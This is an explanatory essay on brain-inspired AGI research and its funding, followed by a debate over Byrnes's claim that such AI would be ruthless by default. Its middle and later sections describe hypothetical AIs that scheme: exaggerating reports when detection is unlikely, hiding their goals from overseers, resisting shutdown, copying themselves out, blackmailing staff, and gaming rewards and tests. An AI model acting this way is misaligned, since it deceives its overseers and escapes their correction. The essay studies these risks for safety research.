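Monty copies only the learning half of the brain. Its movement rules are built in, it learns its models without reward, and Leadholm and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future research. They had not yet tested Monty on moving objects, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a review of the first quarter of that year, lists improvements in modeling objects with parts, a prototype link to a physics simulator, and a finished codebase for ultrasound.

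### New money

Public funding for this kind of work had been running out. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain a year later. According to the MIT Quest for Intelligence (2025), the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines was then in its last year of US government research funding, after twelve years of studying natural and artificial intelligence together. Private backers have since committed a good deal more money.

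The Astera Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, has made the largest commitment. Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao, known for working out how the brain represents faces. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) then announced over $1 billion for AGI research over the next decade. George helped start Numenta and Vicarious, so this is his third attempt, and it has far more money than the first two.

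McCaleb's stated aim is "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". Astera's *Neuro-AI* describes today's models as "dramatically inefficient compared to the human brain" and presents the brain as proof that a better route exists. Another *Neuro-AI* statement from Astera lists research questions, including how an agent can keep adapting to a changing environment. The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reports that Astera's researchers are recording from the brains of mice performing tasks. It also reports that George wants a staff of 30 by the end of 2026 and plans to share the findings publicly. Tsao's program has a broader goal. It says in CCN's *Thank You to Our Sponsors*, from a 2026 neuroscience conference, that it wants to "understand and engineer consciousness", which Byrnes's definition of brain-like AGI doesn't require.

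Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams, is looking for what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm". SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reported that the company was valued at $2.5 billion and that about a fifth of the new money came from Bezos. Flourish plans to study cortical columns with electron microscopes and hopes for a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices. This work again concerns the learning half of the brain, and a wiring map of cortical columns would not reveal which drives the hypothalamus supplies.

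Much of Flourish's pitch to investors concerns electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and the company says a server-grade graphics card uses about 600, or roughly 30 times as much. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) gives the company's target as 20 to 50 watts, a 12- to 30-fold cut, and notes that Flourish has yet to show a working system that matches its ambitions. Meeting the power target would not by itself show how intelligent the system is.

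Yann LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence in Paris, and David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Press reports in early 2026 put each company's first funding round at around a billion dollars. Both companies have designs that resemble parts of Byrnes's model, though neither is trying to copy brain circuits.

LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence combines a world model, an actor, a learned critic and a fixed "intrinsic cost" that acts as pain, pleasure and hunger. The design therefore has both halves, and LeCun expects the fixed part to help keep such machines safe. The experimental support is for the world model. In 2025 his former colleagues at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and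 move objects in laboratories it hadn't seen. That is a more practical result than Monty's, though it took far more data.

Silver wants agents that learn from their own experience instead of from human text. His best evidence is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that in 2017 learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It had a critic and planned ahead, but its programmers gave it the rules of each game and a reward for winning. Silver's approach relies on reward more than any other here, but uses almost nothing from the brain to decide what the rewards should be.

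China has made brain-inspired intelligence part of a national brain project that began in 2021 with a reported budget of about 5 billion yuan. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zeng Yi's group has built BrainCog, free software for assembling networks of spiking neurons. The group has used such networks for perception and decision-making, and for small models of pain and empathy in robots, making it one of the few groups to have worked on anything like social drives. Other researchers at the academy released SpikingBrain in 2025. They converted an existing language model to use spike-like signals, which resemble the brain's, and trained it further on text, so its knowledge still comes from imitation.

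### Chips that work like neurons

SpikingBrain shows how easily people confuse brain-like hardware with brain-like thinking. Neuromorphic chips save power by sending a signal only when something changes and by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, can simulate 1.15 billion neurons on at most 2,600 watts. A year later, Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons and uses about 2,000 watts. Both machines still need a suitable algorithm, since having that many neurons doesn't reveal how to connect them. If someone discovered how the cortex learns, chips like these might be able to run the same process on little power.

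The Biological Computing Co. (2026), a San Francisco company that announced $25 million in funding in February 2026, feeds images and video into living neurons and passes their responses to ordinary AI models. It also hopes to find learning rules that could improve other systems. Such a rule might contribute to brain-like AGI, but the living neurons wouldn't make a system brain-like in Byrnes's sense.

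### Are they still toys?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, published shortly before the first measurements of Monty came out, Byrnes writes that dozens of theories of the cortex's six layers contradict one another, and that the simulations supporting some of them are "unimpressive toy models with no modern practical applications whatsoever". If any of the theories were correct and complete, he argues, a simulation of it could do everything the cortex does, from controlling movement to founding companies. He hopes researchers keep failing until someone has a better plan for making the result safe.

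He is too harsh about applications. Numenta's software monitored real servers and Vicarious sold working robots, though neither business needed anything close to a full theory of the cortex. But by his main test, Monty is still a toy. It recognizes single objects in a simulator, and none of its results concern language or long-term planning.

The test is severe, since a theory could be right about part of the cortex and produce a system that is good only at what that part does. Monty's quick learning from a few views might be an example. But its engineers programmed the coordinate systems and the geometry directly, and Leadholm and colleagues say they were not aiming for biological realism at that level of detail. Their results show that coordinate systems are a good way to recognize objects, but neuroscience would have to determine whether cortical columns use them.

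No project has yet shown a system built on the brain's principles that learns from scratch to see, talk and make long-term plans, let alone one with drives as varied as an animal's. A proposal by Wang (2026), a neuroscientist at New York University, might lead to a fairer test than one based on 77 objects. He wants a shared model of the brain that includes its wiring and cell types, and he would measure the model's intelligence by its combined performance on many cognitive tasks. The model would center on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which supports reasoning and planning, so even this plan starts with the learning half.

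## The view that brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default

Most projects to build brain-like AI have put off deciding what goals it would have. Byrnes thinks that if engineers use today's methods to set those goals, they will get an AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its ends, and that doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies, including its programmers. He set out the argument in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imaginary conversation with an optimist. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.) He considers even a 50% chance that humanity survives continued AI development wildly optimistic.

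Byrnes agrees with an imagined optimist's objection that ruthlessness is a strange and very specific thing to expect, since almost nothing in the world is a ruthless sociopath. His claim is only about how one class of algorithms finds its actions, not about intelligence in general.

### From impressive feats to ruthlessness

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI that can run a company for years or invent a new science can't be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
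2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI has learned to predict what skilled humans would do and does the same, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them.
3. Brain-like AGI would not learn by imitation in this sense, so its ability would have to come from the search.
4. Such a search will use any means that works, unless the designers have found a way to rule it out.
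5. Nobody yet knows how to design a brain-like AGI that cares about people for their own sake. By default, it would treat them as tools or obstacles.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that a brain-like AI wouldn't learn by imitation as a language model does, even though people copy each other all the time. A language model writes the word it predicts, he says, whereas a person who expects to hear a word still has to decide whether to say it, and then move the lips and larynx. People imitate because they want to, and they choose whom to imitate. They are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

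Watching people wouldn't make such an AI care about them either. Sociopaths can understand fairness without feeling moved to act fairly, and hunters can understand a good deal about what their prey wants without caring about its welfare. Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts could learn where the queue leads and what Ahmed wants, but would join the queue only if it already liked ice cream, and would have no reason to care about Ahmed.

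Byrnes thinks a powerful search can turn even a kind goal into a frightening one. The goal "it's good if the human is happy" becomes "make it as likely as possible that the human is happy", and one way to do that is to drug the human by force. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He says people who built reinforcement learning and planning systems before language models became dominant will confirm that these systems are ruthless whenever they work at all, unless the programmers take special care. He doesn't mind ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs chips.

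Language models escape the argument for now, in his view, because they imitate people, and most people aren't ruthless.

### How a reward can produce the wrong goals

The simplest way for a search to go wrong is specification gaming, as when a program paused *Tetris* indefinitely to avoid losing. In the video game *Coast Runners*, an AI learned to collect points by driving its boat in circles instead of finishing the race. If programmers reward an AI for writing code that passes a set of tests, it can replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

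Even designers careful enough to avoid these mistakes can make subtler ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a hospital manager who wants healthy patients might reward an AI for short stays, and the AI could then send sick people home.

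Many researchers now think this worry is out of date, because a language model usually understands what people mean by a request. Byrnes replies that brain-like AGI would get its desires from the reward function, which programmers write in code. The AI might understand perfectly well what the programmers meant, but its desires would still come from what they wrote.

The other way to get the wrong goals is goal misgeneralization, which can happen because the critic judges a plan before the reward function can correct that judgment. Byrnes gives a human example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Someone who has never tried a highly addictive drug may refuse it for fear of addiction. The drug would be very rewarding, but the person's value function rates taking it as a bad plan, so the person never learns otherwise. People can also alter their own rewards.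 For example, an alcoholic can take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is sensible for the alcoholic, but programmers would have good reason to worry about an AI that edited its own reward function to protect its current goals.

Byrnes thinks goal misgeneralization would be a problem for brain-like AGI in only two cases, because the AGI would keep learning. Once it had tried something new, the reward would correct its estimate of that thing's value. The first case is irreversible acts, such as building another AGI or sending a copy of itself to outside computers. The second is experiences that the agent deliberately avoids so that its goals won't change, as people avoid addictive drugs. Researchers often treat goal misgeneralization as a danger whenever an AI meets something new, but Byrnes thinks they are picturing a system that stops learning before its release.

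This restriction is sensible but not very comforting, because most of the disasters that worry Byrnes are irreversible, and a single one would be enough. For mistakes that can be reversed, the correction works only if the reward function registers that the agent did something wrong.

### When dishonesty pays

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. He took the name from behaviorism, a school of psychology that dismissed talk of thoughts and feelings. Almost every reward function in AI research is behaviorist, including game scores and networks trained on human ratings to grade an AI's answers. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that any behaviorist reward function would eventually produce a brain-like AGI that schemes, meaning it acts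 cooperative while looking for chances to escape control.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an AI earns 0.90 for an honest report of its work. If it exaggerates, it earns 0.99 when the overseers don't notice and −1 when they do. If they notice with probability *p*, exaggerating earns on average:

0.99 × (1 − *p*) − 1 × *p* = 0.99 − 1.99*p*

This is more than 0.90 whenever *p* is less than 0.09 ÷ 1.99, or about 4.5%. A harsher penalty reduces the problem but can't remove it. With a penalty of −10, exaggerating still has the higher expected value whenever the chance of detection is below about 0.8%.

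Suppose instead that the overseers catch 10% of exaggerations, so that exaggerating every time earns only 0.79 on average, less than complete honesty. If the chance of detection is 1% on half the occasions and 19% on the other half, an AI that can tell them apart will exaggerate only on the safer half and earn about 0.935 on average, more than it would by always being honest.

Overseers could set traps, giving the AI fake opportunities to break the rules and punishing it for taking them. Byrnes favors this as a check on whether training has worked, but doubts that it would make the AI honest. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take everyone to a country that won't send them back. Few people would expect the prisoner to stay in his cell, because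 the punishments taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him like prison.

Some people hope that an AI would learn "never deceive" because it is a simpler rule than "deceive only when nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that game-playing programs can already learn rules with exceptions. In *Pac-Man*, for example, touching a ghost is bad unless it has turned blue.

Byrnes connects an exaggerated report to an attempt to take over the world by arguing that a copy of the AI loose on the internet would help with almost any goal. The copy could hire ghostwriters and buy computing power for experiments if the AI wanted to write an excellent scientific paper, or blackmail the laboratory's staff if the AI's goal was the reward itself. Byrnes admits that this part of the argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the most rewarding strategy.

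Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, challenged Byrnes on this in the comments. Shah pointed out that training rewards what an AI achieves within a limited time, currently a short one, so it would reward seizing power only if that produced results within that time. He also thought that overseers didn't have to be perfect, as long as the AI couldn't exploit them systematically. He suggested that Byrnes conclude only that scheming might happen.

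Byrnes replied that people's plans can extend well beyond their experience, giving the example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan. He also compared the AI to a child who enjoys climbing trees and says he would like to go to outer space. Keeping the child off a rocket is easy, but it would be very hard to stop him from wanting to go, because that would mean keeping him from ever enjoying a high place. Byrnes's claim was about what the AI would want, whether or not it ever got the chance to act on it.

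Byrnes softened some of his wording after this exchange, but Shah's point about overseers deserves more than a change of wording. If an AI can't tell which deceptions are safe, and the overseers catch enough of them, it gets more reward by being honest. Byrnes has shown that a behaviorist reward can't distinguish an honest agent from a careful liar. His argument also requires the agent to get better at spotting safe opportunities to deceive faster than its overseers get better at removing them. He expects this of a very capable AI, but the arithmetic of rewards can't establish it.

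Byrnes thinks the alternative is a non-behaviorist reward, one that depends partly on the agent's thoughts. He believes human social instincts work this way. But such a reward isn't necessarily safe. Curiosity is one example, and he thinks it makes alignment harder. One reader objected that an AI could also learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity, and Byrnes partly agreed.

### Switching it off and trying again

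Reinforcement learning works despite how unreliable today's methods are, and Byrnes attributes this to what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop". Programmers watch the agent run, and if it misbehaves, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and run it again. For example, when the boat spins in circles to hit objects for points, they can reward it for passing markers along the course, or remove the objects.

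This works because the boat doesn't know that anyone is watching. A more capable agent could work out that if it shows its real goals, people will switch it off and change them. It is then more likely to achieve those goals, whatever they are, if it behaves well until nobody can stop it. The programmers would correct every fault they could see until the agent seemed to have none. They could no longer tell whether they had changed its goals or taught it to hide them, and the next failure they saw might be one they couldn't reverse.

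One reader of the February essay expected commercial pressure to prevent this. The reader argued that customers wouldn't buy dangerous AI, so companies would have several years to find and correct problems while the new systems were still weak. Byrnes expects companies to correct the obvious problems. He argues, for example, that developers know how to train away lies as blatant as those often told by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. He doesn't think such fixes would help with an agent that behaves well whenever anyone is watching, and he expects companies to make a lot of money from such agents until the agents turn against people.

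Byrnes's account would be less convincing if agents went through a long stage of trying to deceive people and doing it badly, because developers would catch many failed attempts and could learn from them. He replies that retraining the agent in the same way would produce the same result, and that punishing signs of scheming might only teach it to hide them. Catching an attempt would be a useful warning, but developers would still need a better reward function.

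### Is there a third way to be capable?

Several readers of the February essay asked how Byrnes knew that imitation and the pursuit of outcomes were the only two explanations for impressive feats. He acknowledged that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. If another approach looked promising, he said, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a reasonable guess about the state of the field, but it doesn't rule out another approach.

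Another reader pointed out that people learn a great deal from surprises, and that this kind of learning is neither imitation nor obviously a way of getting what they want. This is true, but something still has to choose what to do with the knowledge, and Byrnes's argument is about that choice. He also thinks that an AI working alone for centuries would need a standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, or its mistakes would accumulate.

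### Humans pursue outcomes and mostly aren't ruthless

People are the obvious counterexample. By Byrnes's own account, they plan, learn from reward and have built a civilization by doing so, yet most of them care about someone else. He treats them as an exception that evolution produced by giving them social instincts. They give him hope that a safe design exists, but he doesn't regard them as proof, because kindness may also depend on having a human body, living in a human community and growing up at human speed.

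Some readers thought Byrnes was too generous to humanity, given the amount of cruelty in history. He answered with a story about Alice, a retired hospice nurse alone in a remote house with her dying daughter. A blizzard has closed the road, so nobody will know what she does. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes predicted that more than 90% of people in Alice's place would comfort the daughter, though they would gain nothing by it. One of these readers replied that parents are a special case and that many people neglect their own dying parents.

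Byrnes is surely right that people care about others for their own sake. The historical record is relevant to a different worry, that an AI could have such feelings and still treat humans badly, as people often treat their enemies. Byrnes accepts this but says it wouldn't make the AI a ruthless sociopath as he uses the term.

A more serious objection came from a reader who thought humans became kind because pretending is hard. People are good at spotting false friends, the reader argued, so the best way to seem like a good ally was to be one. Developers could select AIs the same way, with better tools, since they can watch everything an AI does and repeat a test as often as they like. Byrnes doubts that pretending is hard for anyone who doesn't mind doing it. People easily keep track of both a television show's plot and its actors' lives, and he thinks lying is tiring mainly for emotional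 reasons. He also argues that a ruthless agent could copy any kind act that turned out to be useful, so being kind should never give an agent an advantage over a ruthless one.

That reasoning seems to predict that evolution would have produced people who care only about having as many grandchildren as possible. Byrnes raises this problem himself and answers that evolution had no way to build such a desire into a brain, and that humans plan too poorly to have made good use of it. Both explanations are plausible. But if he is right, human kindness depends partly on our being bad at planning, and a superintelligence would not have that limitation.

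### Do agents come to want reward?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected to a common picture of reinforcement learning in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that an agent doesn't necessarily come to want the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for picking up litter may come to like picking up litter without wanting to seize the computer that records its reward.

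Byrnes agrees with much of this. He thinks agents tend to want the noticeable things in the world that come just before a reward. If an agent earns a point whenever someone presses a red button on the wall, it will probably come to want people to press the button. It could fully understand the wiring and still not want to break open the wall and short-circuit it. But it would try to take control of the button if it could. For Byrnes's purposes, an agent that deceives people because it likes deceiving them is as dangerous as one that does it for the reward.

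In *Self-dialogue*, a long argument with himself about scheming, he also conceded that an agent trained with rewards won't necessarily choose reward in a new situation. Suppose an agent has tried everything possible in a small world, and recharging batteries earns the most reward there. It will recharge batteries, but this can't show whether it wants reward or just likes charged batteries. Only a new situation could show the difference.

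Some later evidence weighs against Turner's claim. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that agents become more likely to reason explicitly about reward as their training tasks become more varied. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* mentions early signs of something like reward-seeking in current AI. Brain-like AGI would presumably learn from very varied experience, so Turner's claim may be less true of it than of a litter-collecting robot.

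Under Turner's argument, an agent could still have many partial motives, and the decent ones might outweigh the rest. Byrnes accepts that a wish to feel good can be harmless when other motives are stronger. People like to feel good, for example, but they don't kill a friend to get a slightly more comfortable chair. But he doubts that decent motives would last under a behaviorist reward. If an AI earns the same reward for saying what it believes as for saying what it only mostly believes, further training does nothing to keep it fully honest.

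### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, who has worked with Turner on how reward shapes values, disputes a comparison with evolution that pessimists often make. They say that evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Pope replied in 2023 that evolution never trained anyone's desires directly. It shaped the brain's rewards and learning rules, and each person's desires then grew out of experience, whereas AI developers can train the AI itself. He also argued that people like ice cream because they have eaten it and found it rewarding, so developers should avoid rewarding an AI for things they don't want it to do.

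Byrnes largely accepts the first point, and it is one of his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Byrnes expects programmers to write the reward function themselves, so there would be one step between their design and the AI's desires, whereas evolution had two. He thinks this probably makes the problem easier, but he says nobody knows how to write a reward function that would stop the AI from trying to kill everyone. As for not rewarding bad behavior, he would say that overseers can't avoid rewarding it when they fail to notice it.

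Pope also argued, with Nora Belrose, that the brain's fairly crude reward system gives nearly everyone some empathy for friends and family, so AI developers ought to manage at least as well, since they can inspect and adjust every connection in a network. Byrnes agrees that the brain's method is simple. He guesses that the part of the reward function behind compassion and norm-following would fill dozens to hundreds of lines of code. But short code can still be hard to work out, and developers don't yet have it. Pope and Belrose give a good reason to think the problem has a solution, and Byrnes believes it does, but he thinks developers may well build brain-like AGI before they find it.

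### Preferences about more than results

Byrnes is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about mixed preferences. He expects any superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, which are about how the world ends up, because ambitious projects need someone who wants them to succeed. But he thinks it could also care about what happens along the way. An AI that wants a certain woman to have power eventually might lock her up somewhere safe, take over the world and then hand it to her. It couldn't do that if it also wanted her to stay in control throughout.

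In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky and others expect a superintelligence to care only about results unless someone invents a way to prevent it. A reader objected that Yudkowsky had never said this, and Byrnes added a note asking why *anyone* might expect it. He considers three possible reasons:

- **Competition between AIs.** Agents that care only about results might defeat the rest. Byrnes thinks a single AI with mixed preferences could be capable enough to stop any rival from appearing.
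- **Conflict within one AI.** As the AI reflects, its preferences about results might crush its scruples. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, though he is unsure. People who sincerely want to be good friends put their intelligence into being good friends, and don't spend it looking for loopholes.
- **Training.** Better training might favor agents that pursue high reward and nothing else. Byrnes takes this seriously for behaviorist rewards, but not for every possible reward function.

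The reader still worried about loopholes. An AI that merely dislikes killing might build a successor without that dislike, just as someone who hates touching insects will happily pay another person to remove them. An AI that wants more people to be alive, by contrast, would make sure its successor wanted the same. Byrnes suggested that a sense of responsibility could close the loophole, because anyone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. He wasn't sure that a superintelligence would still accept this idea after reflecting on it.

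If mixed preferences can last, an AI could pursue outcomes without being ruthless, and the danger would come mainly from the reward functions that engineers now use. The February essay is easier to defend under this interpretation than as a claim about every system that plans. Under this interpretation, Byrnes's prediction also depends on whether engineers learn to write a better reward function before they learn to build the rest of the AI.

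## The view that engineered drives would make brain-like AI safe

Some of the researchers who most want to build this kind of AI agree with Byrnes that its behavior would depend on drives that engineers write. They regard this as good news because humans inherited fear, greed and ambition from animals that needed them, and an engineer could leave them out.

### Hawkins and the older brain

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins compares what the cortex learns to a map. A general can use a map to surround an army and a trader can use the same map to reach a market, because the map has no goals of its own. Hawkins thinks the urges to survive, reproduce and dominate come from older parts of the brain, so an engineer who copied only the cortex would leave those urges out. He accepts that a useful machine needs goals and expects its designers to supply them deliberately.

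Hawkins therefore doubts the well-known story in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up the Earth doing so. The machine would have to obey its first order, ignore every later one, and be able to defeat all human efforts to stop it. Since designers choose a machine's motives, Hawkins asks why anyone would build one like that. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a related argument in *Scientific American* in 2019, writing that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans happen to have both.

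Byrnes agrees that an AI wouldn't spontaneously develop an urge to dominate. But an AI needs a goal to do useful work, and he thinks the danger comes from having one. An AI with the goal of designing a better solar cell can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that even without a survival instinct. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way very different goals give an agent the same reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals.

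A machine could therefore ignore later orders without anyone designing it to, because if it wants the solar cell, an order to stop is one more obstacle. The machine Hawkins has in mind would instead want to do whatever people currently ask, and someone would have to write a reward function that makes it want this. Hawkins treats that as a design choice but doesn't explain how to do it, so Byrnes is more convincing when he treats it as the unsolved problem.

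Designers could try to avoid the problem by building an AI with no preferences about the future. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes answers that such an AI would do nothing important, and that a less careful company would soon overtake its makers. A competitor may overtake them, but that wouldn't make their own AI dangerous. Hawkins could fairly reply that the AI would still be useful, just as a good map is useful even though people have to decide where to go.

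### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun gives much more detail about where the drives would go. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans its actions so as to minimize discomfort. LeCun (2022) also summarized what each part does in a talk that April. The protection is mostly in one half of one module:

| Module | What it does | Its part in safety |
|---|---|---|
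| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the current task | Can strengthen or weaken drives |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Has to notice the danger |
| World model | Predicts the results of possible actions | Lets the agent foresee harm before acting |
| Intrinsic cost | Computes immediate discomfort by fixed rules | Holds the drives and the hard-coded limits |
| Critic | Learns to predict future discomfort | Warns of costs beyond the next few steps |
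| Short-term memory | Stores past states and their costs | Supplies examples for training the critic |
| Actor | Searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost | Has to take the limits into account in every plan |

The intrinsic cost would rise when the agent is damaged, runs low on power or wields a dangerous tool. It would fall when people nearby are happy or praise the agent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that breaking a hard-coded rule of behavior would also count as discomfort. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable, whether by learning or by outside interference, so that the agent can't drift towards bad behavior.

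In simplified form, the agent adds up the following over all the states it expects a plan to lead to:

cost of a state = weight₁ × drive₁ + weight₂ × drive₂ + … + critic's estimate

Suppose a kitchen robot is holding a knife, and a child is standing between it and the sink. Walking straight past the child carries a penalty of 1 for time and 50 for carrying a blade near a person, or 51 in total. Putting the knife down first carries a penalty of only 3, for time, so the robot puts it down.

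In later talks LeCun has called this approach objective-driven AI, and the limits "guardrails". He contrasts it with language models, whose good behavior comes from training that an unusual request can sometimes get around. The robot's guardrail stays in the sum whatever its owner asks for, which is an advantage. The approach would also let engineers add a rule without retraining the whole system.

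But the configurator can weaken the knife rule by adjusting its weight. If it cuts the weight from 1 to 0.02, the cost of walking past the child is only 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2, and the robot does that instead. The rule also depends on perception. If the robot doesn't recognize a child under a blanket as a person, the cost of walking past falls to 1.

Byrnes's reply, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (May 2023), begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun includes among the possible drives. Byrnes argues that an AI that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people may not recharge it, has a reason to make sure it never needs their permission. Removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because an AI may need curiosity to learn, and wanting a better solar cell would also give it a reason to avoid needing people's permission.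 Treating the AI well wouldn't be enough either, because sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and treating them kindly doesn't make them kind.

LeCun's paper devotes only a few phrases to the drives meant to make the agent care about people, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. He imagines asking people to watch video from a robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" Engineers would train a network to predict the combined score, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. An AI could get high scores from this network by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. It might also discover that films with certain odd textures score higher than any real person, and be driven to watch them on a loop.

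Ordinary testing would probably miss such cases, because the AI itself is searching for them. The agent is drawn to anything the frozen network overrates and to any plan the critic overrates. Byrnes sees some promise in penalizing unfamiliar plans, but the obvious versions of such a penalty would also stop the AI from inventing anything.

One reader objected that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the network harder to fool. But people would then have to decide which of the AI's unlabeled concepts were good or bad, and those concepts would keep changing while the cost module stayed the same. Another reader suggested training networks to translate the concepts into text, and slowing the AI's learning so much that its higher-level concepts would hardly change in five years. Slower learning would reduce the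 mismatch, but it would sacrifice much of the continual learning that makes the design attractive. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes further changes to the architecture. It also recommends studying the design even if nobody builds it, as practice in finding flaws in safety plans written by AI.

LeCun's paper lays out a vision and is sketchy throughout, but Byrnes doesn't accept this as an excuse for leaving the drives vague. He writes that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, how to make it care about humans wouldn't be just another detail to settle later. LeCun has said that alignment will be manageable, but that all of this is speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI. He often compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable through years of refinement. The comparison works as long as engineers can see the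 failures and survive them, and Byrnes doesn't expect either to be true of a very capable agent.

### Letting users adjust the reward

LeCun would fix the drives in advance, but David Silver and Richard Sutton would let them change. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to the common practice of having experts judge an AI's answer before anyone has tried it, because the AI can then never find a better strategy than the experts can recognize. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. For example, someone who has eaten a cake gives a better signal than an expert who has only judged the recipe.

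A single measure would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so they propose a network that chooses and combines measures to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness", the reward might be:

reward = *a* × steps taken + *b* × hours of sleep − *c* × resting heart rate

The agent learns to raise this number. Meanwhile a slower process adjusts *a*, *b* and *c* to raise the user's reported satisfaction. If the agent starts with nearly all the weight on steps and its user complains of exhaustion, the weight shifts towards sleep. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, and say that a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning.

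Supporters of this view also argue that a brain-like AI's behavior could change before it did serious harm. People often set goals for one another and change them when someone exploits a loophole. Similarly, signs of human concern could change the reward of an AI built to make paperclips long before it used up the planet. An agent that keeps learning could also notice that it is upsetting people and stop, while a fixed program would carry on. Finally, progress that depends on physical experiments takes time, since a new drug, for example, still needs trials.

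Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. Silver also said in a DeepMind podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* by listing ways an agent could earn the reward. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent can attach it to a paint shaker. It can improve the user's sleep with drugs. Given five years to teach someone Spanish, it could send out copies of itself to earn or steal money for excellent tutors or a bribe for the examiner. Using human feedback as the reward has the same problem, because the agent can threaten people until they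 report that they are satisfied.

Byrnes adds that a clever method for choosing among reward functions doesn't help if all the available ones are dangerous. He calls the set of reward functions that a hundred adjustable weights can produce "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He hasn't proved that every combination is bad, and most would be harmless in a weak agent. Silver and Sutton's method would probably work well for a fitness coach that can only send messages, since it can't force anyone onto a treadmill and its user can easily tell it to stop. The method fails when an agent can control the feedback that is supposed to correct it, and they don't say how to prevent that. The slowness of drug trials doesn't help much either, since an agent doesn't need a laboratory to deceive someone or copy itself.

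Shorter-term goals would remove some of the incentive to misbehave. An agent rewarded only for the next hour of exercise would gain little from stealing money over five years. Other researchers at DeepMind have studied MONA, a method that discourages agents from carrying out long plans that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton want agents to find such plans because they expect the plans to produce discoveries. Byrnes agrees with them that AGI probably needs long-term goals, but he considers this unfortunate.

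Sutton has asked in a talk why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Sutton himself makes many predictions about such AIs in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by reasoning about how they would learn. Byrnes thinks this is the right method and wants Sutton to apply it to the reward function as well.

### What brain research could contribute

Patrick Mineault and colleagues take a broader approach in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap whose many co-authors include Zador and Adam Marblestone. Their starting point is that humans are the only known generally intelligent agents, and usually explore safely, cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate. They assess several ways to carry these qualities over to AI.

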